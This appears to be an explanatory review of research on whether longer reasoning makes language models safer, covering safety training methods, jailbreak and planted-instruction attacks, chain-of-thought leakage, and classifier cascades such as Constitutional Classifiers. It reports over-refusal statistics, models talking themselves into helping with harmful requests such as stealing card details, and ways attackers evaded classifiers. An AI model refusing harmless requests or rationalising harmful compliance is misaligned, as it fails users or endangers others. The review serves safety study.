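When a request hides one harmful idea among *k* harmless ones, the harmful idea makes up half the request if *k* is 1, but only a twentieth if *k* is 19. Under simplified assumptions about how a model learns from its own text, the number of safety judgements needed for a refusal provably grows at least in proportion to *k*. Real requests don't divide neatly into separate ideas, but the proof shows how disguising a harmful request could make a fixed amount of safety reasoning insufficient.

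The RAPO training method teaches a model to begin its reasoning with a paragraph about safety. During reinforcement learning, a judge model assesses how complex the request is and whether the paragraph suits that complexity. A suitable paragraph scores 1, one that is too shallow or too long scores 0, and one with no safety content scores −1. The model also gains a point for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and loses one otherwise.

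The next table compares RAPO with TARS, which the researchers retrained on their own data. The attack success rates come from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. The over-refusal rates come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
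| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | Original | 62.3% | 0.8% |
| | TARS | 35.3% | 8.0% |
| | RAPO | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | Original | 70.9% | 2.4% |
| | TARS | 26.7% | 6.2% |
| | RAPO | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | Original | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| | TARS | 44.6% | 7.6% |
| | RAPO | 5.6% | 6.4% |

Both methods stopped many more attacks but raised the over-refusal rate of every model. RAPO had the lowest attack success rate each time, though its inventors may have tuned it more carefully than the other method.

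The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The original 1.7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 70.9%. After training with a reward only for handling the request correctly, the rate was 22.3%. Adding the reward for suitable reasoning lowered it to 15.8%, while using the reasoning reward alone gave 34.4%. Rewarding the quality of safety reasoning therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

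### Setting the length directly

In these experiments, the models mostly chose how long to think, so harder requests tended to get longer reasoning. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the length in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. They started with models of 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters that could already follow an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. They then trained these models on safety examples, each with a random target of up to 4,000 tokens. The reward depended on how safe the answer was and how closely the model kept to the target.

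The researchers tested both models on 60 jailbreak requests at reasoning lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, and safety improved with length. Because they set the length, this is more direct evidence of an effect than a correlation between long reasoning and safe answers. But the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 provided the training reward and also scored the test, so the models may partly have learned its quirks. The safety test also had no harmless requests, so the models may have become more likely to refuse any request.

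The experiment also shows why the number of tokens is an imperfect measure of computation. Storing a model's parameters with less precision makes each token faster to generate. With 8-bit precision, the smaller model took 19 seconds to reason for 2,048 tokens. At full precision, it took 15 seconds to reason for 1,024 tokens and was about equally safe. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits reduced safety much more, lowering the share of safe answers at 512 tokens from 40% to 10%. A developer who compresses a model so that it can reason for longer may therefore lose more safety than the extra reasoning adds.

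*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that other open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when forced to reason for longer. The effect reversed when attackers could see the chain of thought.

### How quickly the benefits shrink

Even a very short chain of thought can make a large difference. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how false comments on simple web pages affect models that choose browser actions without reasoning first. For example, a page might list A as 2 and B as 3, with a comment claiming that A really meant −2 and B meant −3, which would reverse the answer to whether A was greater than B. Four such models chose the correct action 91.0% of the time on clean pages, but at least one of two false comments fooled them on 81.2% of tasks.

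On a smaller set of 48 tasks, OpenAI's Luna Decisions, which doesn't reason, answered correctly on 38.5% of the manipulated pages. GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model built from the same base, answered correctly on 95.8% at low effort, using fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. This is a large improvement for very little computation, though the two models may differ in more than their reasoning, and the tasks were simple arithmetic. When the researchers instead told the fast models to consider outside comments cautiously, false claims about what the numbers meant became more effective against three of the four.

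Harder cases benefit from more reasoning. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete pieces, scattered them through long texts, and asked models to put the information together. When a text of 64,000 tokens contained the whole request in one place, 15 leading models responded safely 95% of the time on average, but this fell to 40–45% when they had to assemble the request from pieces. The models could usually assemble harmless requests that had been split in the same way, so the main problem was recognising the harm.

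In a test of reasoning effort, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Each increase in effort removed close to half of the remaining unsafe responses, which fell from 73.0% to 35.4% and then to 19.6%. The gain in safe responses shrank from 38 percentage points in the first step to 16 in the second.

Whether this is fast enough to keep up with growing harm depends on how much each step increased the computation. If each step doubled it, the result would be close to the favourable case described earlier, in which every doubling halves the misses. If each step multiplied it by five, using ten times the computation would still leave more than a third of the unsafe responses.

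### Which models benefit

Most experiments that varied the length of reasoning used OpenAI's first reasoning models or small open ones. These experiments give good evidence that more reasoning helps such models apply a clear policy, especially when the models start from little or no reasoning. For newer and larger models, the benefit seems to depend more on the model and the attack. One attack in *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 99.0% of the time against GPT-5 Chat. With reasoning effort set to low, it succeeded 33.7% of the time against the reasoning model GPT-5 but 93.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

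The image tests suggest one reason for such differences. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered images fooled OpenAI's model 46% of the time at first and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. The paper proposes that extra reasoning helps more when a model's training has prepared it for the kind of input the attacker uses. A model that misperceives an altered image will reason from false information, however long it thinks.

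Researchers tested an open reasoning model that can process images and found that longer reasoning did little to help it resist altered images. They then retrained only the part that processes images, using altered examples, and longer reasoning helped much more. For a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the original model's chain of thought mentioned the snout four times but concluded that it wasn't there, and the model gave the wrong answer. The retrained model's chain of thought mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. Against attacks like these, a developer may need to spend computation on training before extra reasoning is worthwhile.

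## When does longer reasoning fail to help, or do harm?

A model may in effect settle on refusing or complying before it writes a long chain of thought, in which case the developer pays for reasoning that doesn't change the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), a Princeton study, tested for this in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The study used 2,500 harmful requests written to get past a model's rules and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which sound harmful. It used a vote of four safety classifiers to determine whether each answer was a refusal.

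### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

A model internally represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. Ri and colleagues used the list for the first token of the chain of thought to train a probe, a simple statistical predictor of whether the final answer would be a refusal.

They scored the probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that the model went on to refuse than to a randomly chosen one that it went on to answer. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect probe earns 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. A second probe, which used only the text of the first token, did little better than guessing. The useful signal appeared in the model's internal numbers just as it finished reading the request.

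An early decision may be the right one. It does not take long reasoning to recognize that a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, and Ri and colleagues accept that predictability alone is not a fault. But many of the decisions in these tests were wrong. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the harmless ones.

A predictable answer could also still be open to change, so the researchers tested how much the reasoning mattered. They had each model write eight chains of thought per request, cut each chain after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from each shortened chain. If *q* is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, then

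continuation variance = the average of 4*q*(1 − *q*) over the chains

The score is 0 when all eight answers match, 0.44 when they split seven to one, and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin toss, the average score would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. The models scored below 0.2 after writing only 20% of the reasoning chain, and the score fell further as the chain grew.

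This formula measures whether answers from the same piece of reasoning agree. It would not detect a model that always complied after a fifth of its chain and always refused at the end. A more direct test compared 32 answers per request with thinking switched on and 32 with it off. The majority verdict stayed the same for 70–97% of requests. Where it changed, no model got better at handling both harmful and harmless requests. Three became more willing to comply with both, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Forcing the models to reason past their usual stopping point made little further difference.

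In 15–34% of chains, the model appeared to deliberate, swinging at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. The researchers generated 100 answers from the text before each swing and 100 from the text after it, and found no significant difference for 71–92% of the swings. Nearly all the other swings moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so these models can deliberate about safety but rarely do.

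### Caution instead of judgement

If models seldom deliberate about safety on their own, a developer might prompt or train them to do so. Ri and colleagues tested nine such methods, two of which are shown in the table. One starts every chain with the sentence "Let's think about safety first". The other is RAPO, the training method that rewards a suitable opening paragraph about safety. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate.

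| Model | Original | Opening sentence | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

The opening sentence made every model safer against harmful requests but worse at handling harmless ones. With it, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 71.9% of harmless requests and only 68.1% of harmful ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

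RAPO's results are somewhat better than that conclusion suggests. Qwen3-8B originally refused 13.1% of harmful requests and 6.0% of harmless ones, a gap of 7 percentage points. After RAPO it refused 65.3% and 35.0%, a gap of 30 points. The gap can widen somewhat when a very permissive model simply becomes more cautious, but an increase this large suggests that the model also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. RAPO made Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. Those models mark their reasoning differently from the models RAPO was designed for, and the researchers had to adapt the method, which may explain part of the failure.

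The over-refusal rates are also much higher than the 9.6% that the RAPO paper reported for a Qwen model of the same size, but that paper used an easier set of harmless requests.

### Rewarding a model for thinking it through

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, agree that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp", but they attribute this to training. On 1,000 harmful requests, the four open models they examined rarely explored what a harmful answer would involve. When the models did, their answers tended to be harmful. In mathematics, by contrast, a reasoning model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover.

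Their model, SEAR, learns to do something similar. On harmful requests, training rewards the chain of thought for exploring the harmful interpretation and the final answer for being safe. As in TARS, a moderation tool measures harmfulness, and training rewards helpfulness on harmless requests. The reward for exploration stops growing once measured harmfulness reaches 0.3 out of 1.

The method worked only when each reward applied to its own part of the text. When Kim and Kumar gave every token the sum of both rewards, the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. With separate rewards, the 1.5-billion-parameter SEAR had a better balance of errors than other open models of its class and size, including TARS, which Kim also helped develop. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter TARS model.

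This partly answers the Princeton results. Ri and colleagues did not test SEAR or TARS, so their finding covers only the training methods they tried, not what better rewards could achieve. But the evidence for SEAR comes from small models, and its chains of thought contain harmful material by design, so it matters who can read them.

### When outsiders can read the reasoning

Many developers hide the raw chain of thought from users, but open models and some commercial ones show it. Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they made it answer immediately, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

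Longer reasoning helped with some tasks when only the final answer was judged. The model QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. But longer reasoning hardly affected whether models refused harmful requests; Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

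The researchers then checked the chain of thought itself and counted a failure if the forbidden content appeared anywhere in it. By this measure, longer reasoning worsened results on every task. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the success rate against planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its success at keeping secrets fell by roughly 60%, and models' success with harmful requests fell by 20–40%.

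Probability explains the reversal. Suppose each token has at least a chance *p* of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it. The chance that a chain of *L* tokens reveals something is then at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Even if *p* varies from token to token, the total risk can never fall as the chain grows, because later text doesn't erase what a reader has already seen. But it can stop rising. Once a model has firmly committed to a refusal, it might write thousands more tokens without adding any risk.

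The practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. A secret or dangerous instructions are just as useful to an attacker in the chain of thought as in the answer. But someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change what the model finally does, and gains little if the model considers the instruction and then ignores it. The steepest fall in Wu and colleagues' results is on this second kind of attack, where exposing the chain of thought matters least.

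Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk, but some remains. Models increasingly use tools while they reason, so an unsafe step can have consequences before there is an answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this with open models and found that one model's resistance to unsafe tool use fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public contest with fewer than 8,000 attempts, participants got both of OpenAI's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each.

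Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* that attackers can use inference-time compute too. A developer that doubles its model's reasoning may therefore face attackers who have also doubled theirs.

### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request when nobody is trying to trick it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models given extra training in mathematics or programming. They asked one of them for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. In its chain of thought, the model noted that the request was a problem, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. The user had not said so, but the model then helped.

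On a set of 313 openly harmful requests, the original models complied less than 5% of the time, while the versions trained to reason complied 60–95% of the time. Self-persuasion of this kind appeared in 20–60% of the harmful answers. The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases of self-persuasion, the chain correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models whether each request was safe, the models classified 95–99% of them as unsafe.

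To find out what had changed, the researchers located two patterns in one model's internal numbers, one linked to complying and the other to seeing a request as harmful. The extra training had strengthened the first pattern. The second weakened as the model wrote sentences imagining an innocent motive for the request. When the researchers artificially strengthened the second pattern, the model refused again, which is good evidence that those sentences contributed to the harmful answers.

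The same thing happens with disguised requests. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models had recognised the harm and then overridden that judgement in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. They also classified the excuses that five of the models gave. For each model, the most common excuse was that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable, which accounted for over 55% of cases. Inventing a harmless purpose accounted for another 37–41%.

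A small experiment with a medical model also found that a model can recognize an unsafe request without refusing it. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), internal signs of concern appeared while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it refused, and none of the 20 harmless ones. The same signs appeared for six unsafe requests that it answered.

None of this proves that longer reasoning makes self-persuasion more likely. Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning chain at 500 tokens, so their results can't show the effect of length. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 39.2% of the time when it reasoned first and 4.2% of the time when it didn't. But the model chose when to reason, and it may have done so mostly on requests it was going to answer anyway.

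Self-persuasion also seems fairly easy to correct. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, and it then refused over 95% of harmful requests while remaining about as good at other reasoning. Mao and colleagues rewrote only the steps where a model's reasoning went wrong and trained it on the corrected chains. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the average attack success rate over five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while the average score in science, mathematics and programming fell from 85.8% to 84.9%.

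However, their main comparison included no harmless requests that sound harmful, and a model should imagine an innocent motive for many of those. SafeKey, one of the rival methods in the comparison, also did well against harmful requests, but when Ri and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, the over-refusal rate rose from 6% to 28%.

### When the model misreads the input

The image tests described earlier suggested that reasoning helps little if a model misperceives an image. To test this more broadly, McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that can process images, with no training, a little training, or a lot of training on altered images. Each version labeled 200 altered pictures, choosing from 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the picture.

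| Training on altered images | Immediate answer | After a description | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 |

McDonald and colleagues consider only the two trained models' gains statistically reliable. But the untrained model's gain is not much smaller, and with 200 pictures the difference could easily be due to chance.

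A tougher test, in which an attacker could keep adjusting the image, gives clearer evidence. The researchers added computation by repeating the defensive instruction in the prompt. Five repetitions raised the average number of adjustments needed to fool the heavily trained model from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the untrained model. The lightly trained model benefited somewhat when the alterations were smaller, and so closer to those it had seen in training, but hardly at all when they were large.

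Using a larger model did not make up for missing preparation. In a harder version of the labelling test, with 1,000 labels, describing the picture first raised accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5% for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.0% to 18.0% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither gain was statistically reliable.

Preparation can also make a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Without a description, the heavily trained LLaVA answered 62.0% of questions correctly, compared with 69.5% for the untrained one. A developer may accept that loss for a system that attackers are likely to target, but not for every product.

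### Where in the network the computation happens

Longer reasoning adds tokens, but a developer can also change how much computation goes into each token. Some newer language models save computation by skipping layers that seem unnecessary, instead of passing every token through all of them. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that skipping layers can damage safety. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, gave harmful answers to 8.3% of a set of disguised requests, while FlexiDepth, a version that skips layers, did so for 41.7%.

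Li and Harris then restored one skipped layer at a time, so each test added the same kind of computation in a different place. Restoring layer 18 or 20 while the model read the request cut the rate of harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect.

The effect of restoring skipped layers also depended on when they were restored. Restoring all of them only while FlexiDepth read the request lowered its rate of harmful answers from 41.7% to 9.6%, but raised its rate of refusing harmless requests on another test from 12.0% to 27.6%. Restoring them only while it wrote the answer left the rate of harmful answers at 36.4%. Both error rates fell below 8% only when the layers were restored in both phases.

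In the experiments, the model's internal numbers also marked 62 of 200 harmful requests as dangerous by layer 20, but the model still answered them. In a few cases, running or skipping a single later layer changed whether the model answered or refused.

SafeDepth, the researchers' own method, learns which layers to run for each token. Compared with FlexiDepth, it reduced harmful answers from 41.7% to 30.2% and used 24.5% less computation per answer. These results only weakly support skipping layers, because the unmodified model was much safer and used even less computation (about 4.0 trillion operations per answer, against 5.3 trillion for SafeDepth). It used more computation per token because it ran every layer, but its answers were half as long. However, it wrongly refused 21.9% of harmless requests of a similar style, compared with 8.6% for SafeDepth. For safety budgets, the more useful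 finding is that the same amount of added computation can cut harmful answers by more than half or have no effect, depending on where it is added.

### Fitting the positive and negative results together

Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict with the encouraging experiments. OpenAI's early reasoning models and the open models that Wu and colleagues tested gained most on tasks with an unambiguous rule, and they gained little or nothing in some tests with harmful requests. The Princeton study used only harmful and harmless requests, where the right answer often depends on the user's unstated purpose.

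The amount of reasoning matters too. Ri and colleagues found that answers were mostly settled after a fifth of the chain, so the first few sentences could still be valuable. In the test with false comments on web pages, a model needed fewer than 30 reasoning tokens to resist nearly all of the comments. A developer could conclude from these results that a little reasoning is worth the compute but a lot often isn't.

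Some tasks do seem to need longer reasoning. When harmful requests were scattered in pieces through a long text, responses kept getting safer as effort rose. The model couldn't judge such a request until it had put the pieces together. The Princeton requests were disguised, but the model could judge each one as soon as it had read it. Research on other kinds of reasoning problem fits this explanation. Ri and colleagues cite studies in which a probe could often read the answer to an easy problem from the model's first few tokens, but did much worse on hard problems.

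The effect of model size is less clear. The Princeton team found the same early separation between refusals and compliance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but did not run the full set of tests on it or examine the largest commercial models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested several commercial models at different effort settings, measuring how often they put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of two actions. Higher effort reduced this in several models, but not consistently across all of them.

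Training may matter more than size. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that telling models to think step by step had only small, mixed effects on how often they refused harmless requests, while changing the kind of refusals they were trained on had a large effect. TARS and SEAR achieved a better balance between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones with only 1.5 billion parameters, because their training rewarded them for handling both kinds of request well. Results for RAPO still conflict: it did excellently in its inventors' tests but much less well in tests at Princeton, which used harder requests and unfamiliar models. A developer can't assume that a gain from safety reasoning will carry over to its own system, so it has to measure both error rates there at each level of reasoning effort.

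## What do separate safety checkers gain from reasoning?

Developers who can't rely on the main model's own reasoning can have a second model check its work. They can train the checker only to judge, since it doesn't have to help the user, and can replace it without changing the main model. But reasoning improves some checkers much more than others, and for many simple decisions a model that gives a label without reasoning first does just as well.

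### Learning from examples or reading the rules

OpenAI calls its internal checker of this kind Safety Reasoner. The company trained it by giving a model policies and content to label, and rewarding labels that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new system, it often starts with strict policies and a lot of safety reasoning (up to 16% of total compute in some launches), then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks occur in practice. For images and Sora 2 videos, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and can block it during generation.

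The open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, comes in two sizes with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares both with Safety Reasoner and with three models not specially trained as checkers. In the hardest test, each model had to apply several policies to the same content, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The other two tests used public data and the F1 score, which is high only if a checker catches most unsafe content and most of what it flags is unsafe.

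| Model | Trained as a checker | Every policy right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | Yes | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | No | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

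The scores in the first test look low partly because the test is strict. A checker with an independent 86% chance of judging each of five policies correctly would get all five right only 47% of the time. Special training raised the smaller open model's score from 32.1% to 43.6%, while using a model six times as large added less than half a point. The table doesn't show how much reasoning helps, because all six models reason.

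OpenAI states two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Its reasoning takes time and computation, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. The company therefore recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or fast-changing harms, subtle subjects, and cases where a developer has few examples and can wait for the verdict.

A checker may also read a policy without following it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a piece of content broke, which made the content acceptable. The small general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a larger model trained to apply custom policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. It had apparently learned what violations usually look like and kept flagging them after the rule was gone. Reasoning made the general model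 respond better to changes in the policy, which is the main advantage of a checker that reads one.

### Whether the reasoning improves the verdict

Reasoning checkers often score higher than older classifiers, but they also tend to be larger and to have newer training data. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, isolated the effect of reasoning by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter model in two ways on 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and a written justification. One version learned to write the justification and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, respectively.

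A different kind of network, with 395 million parameters, reads the text once and outputs a label. It scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation. When Na had the reasoning checker write new chains of thought for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them. As with the models in the Princeton study, its answer was mostly determined before it started to write.

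These tests require a single judgement, such as whether a request is harmful. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps or its rules depend on each other. *SafePyramid* (2026), which compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, supports this. Extra effort made little difference when the model could apply each rule separately, and helped mainly when rules interacted or the policy used an unfamiliar framework.

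A checker could therefore reason only about the difficult policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a model that reads a list of policies, predicts which will be hard to apply to the content, and writes out its reasoning only for those. If it predicts that 3 of 20 policies will be hard, it writes 3 chains of thought instead of 20. *AdaGuard* reports that this is as accurate as reasoning about every policy.

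Reasoning can also make a checker worse at catching harmful content with very few false alarms, which is the job developers most need it for. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. With reasoning and its normal settings, it caught 76.9% of unsafe content but also flagged 15.3% of safe content. That would mean about 153,000 false alarms in a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful. When the researchers limited the checker to flagging at most 1% of safe content, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe content with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

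The explanation is that reasoning made mistaken alarms harder to filter out. The checker gives each text a probability of being unsafe, and a developer can reduce mistaken alarms by raising the probability needed for an alarm. This works if mistaken alarms have lower probabilities than correct ones, but reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote its chain of thought. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning recovered the strengths of both modes, but required running the checker twice.

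### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade reduces the cost of a slow checker by running it on only a few cases. If the first check costs *a* and the second costs *b*, both as fractions of the cost of the answer, and the first check passes on a fraction *p* of cases, then

overhead = *a* + *p* × *b*

As an invented example, suppose the first check uses 1% as much computation as generating the answer and sends 5% of cases to the second check, which uses as much computation as the answer. Checking then adds an average of 1% + 5% × 100% = 6% to the computation. If the first check catches 98% of harmful cases and the second catches 95% of the harmful cases it receives, together they catch 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. Running the second check on every case would add 100%, and would catch 95% if it did equally well on all harmful cases. The cascade's detection rate is about 2 percentage points lower,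 but it uses 94% less computation for checking.

This assumes that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns to fool the first check never faces the second, so the weakest part of the system determines how hard it is to beat. Developers respond by making the first check very sensitive. This produces false alarms, which account for nearly all of the second check's cost. The next table keeps the same costs and assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful.

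| False alarms from the first check | Cases passed on | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of harmless requests | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 21.1% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 98% of the cases that reach the second check are harmless. Doubling the false-alarm rate would raise the overhead by five percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point for doubling the number of harmful requests. A developer can therefore save more computation by reducing false alarms in the lightweight first check than by making the more intensive second check a little faster.

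### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a checker that is trained from a written policy but doesn't reason in text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content. Language models used it to generate training examples, then translated, reworded and disguised them. When the rules change, Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, but nobody has to label the examples by hand. One classifier reads the user's input, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it at any token.

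Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none reported a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist jailbreaks.

The improved version used smaller classifiers and covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and had an overhead of 23.7%. It was also more robust than a general Claude model that Anthropic had prompted to reason about each case, and it refused less and cost less. That model had no special training as a checker, so the comparison is stronger evidence for training than against reasoning.

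Almost all of this overhead comes from reading. In the conversations Anthropic sampled, the input averaged 19,323 tokens and the answer 607. The classifiers had to read both but wrote only one token, so the overhead depends mainly on how much less compute the small model needs than the large one to read the same text.

Attackers then found new ways around the classifiers, for example by getting the model to write answers in a code that made sense only together with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that judges the question and answer together. It was more robust but used 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

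To reduce computation, they built a cascade in which a first check screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second. The first check took about a third as much computation to run as the second. If running the second check once is one unit, the first check used an average of 0.33 units per input and the second used 0.10, so the first accounted for 77% of the total. Fewer false alarms would have saved little, because even the first check took too much computation to run on all traffic.

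The final system replaces the first check with a probe, a simple predictor like the one in the Princeton study. The probe uses internal numbers the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

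| System | Cost, relative to the earlier pair | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. They found 13 in the earlier pair and one in the final system, which they tried to break about 198,000 times. At the earlier pair's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the reward programme found some for the cascade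 without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version. These percentages are for different main models, so the drop from 100% to 3.5% in the table is the fairer comparison.

### Reasoning without writing

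Checkers can also save computation by reasoning inside the network instead of in written text. The checker ARBITER writes the best case that a request is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and compares them. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a model called LR-Guard to do something similar without writing any of this text.

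LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens to the end of each request: 8 for the harmless case, 8 for the harmful case and 16 for comparing the two. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers at these positions to resemble ARBITER's at the matching stage of its written reasoning. Because the tokens are already in place, the model can process them all in one pass instead of generating them one by one. It then writes a short verdict and lists any phrases that make the request unsafe.

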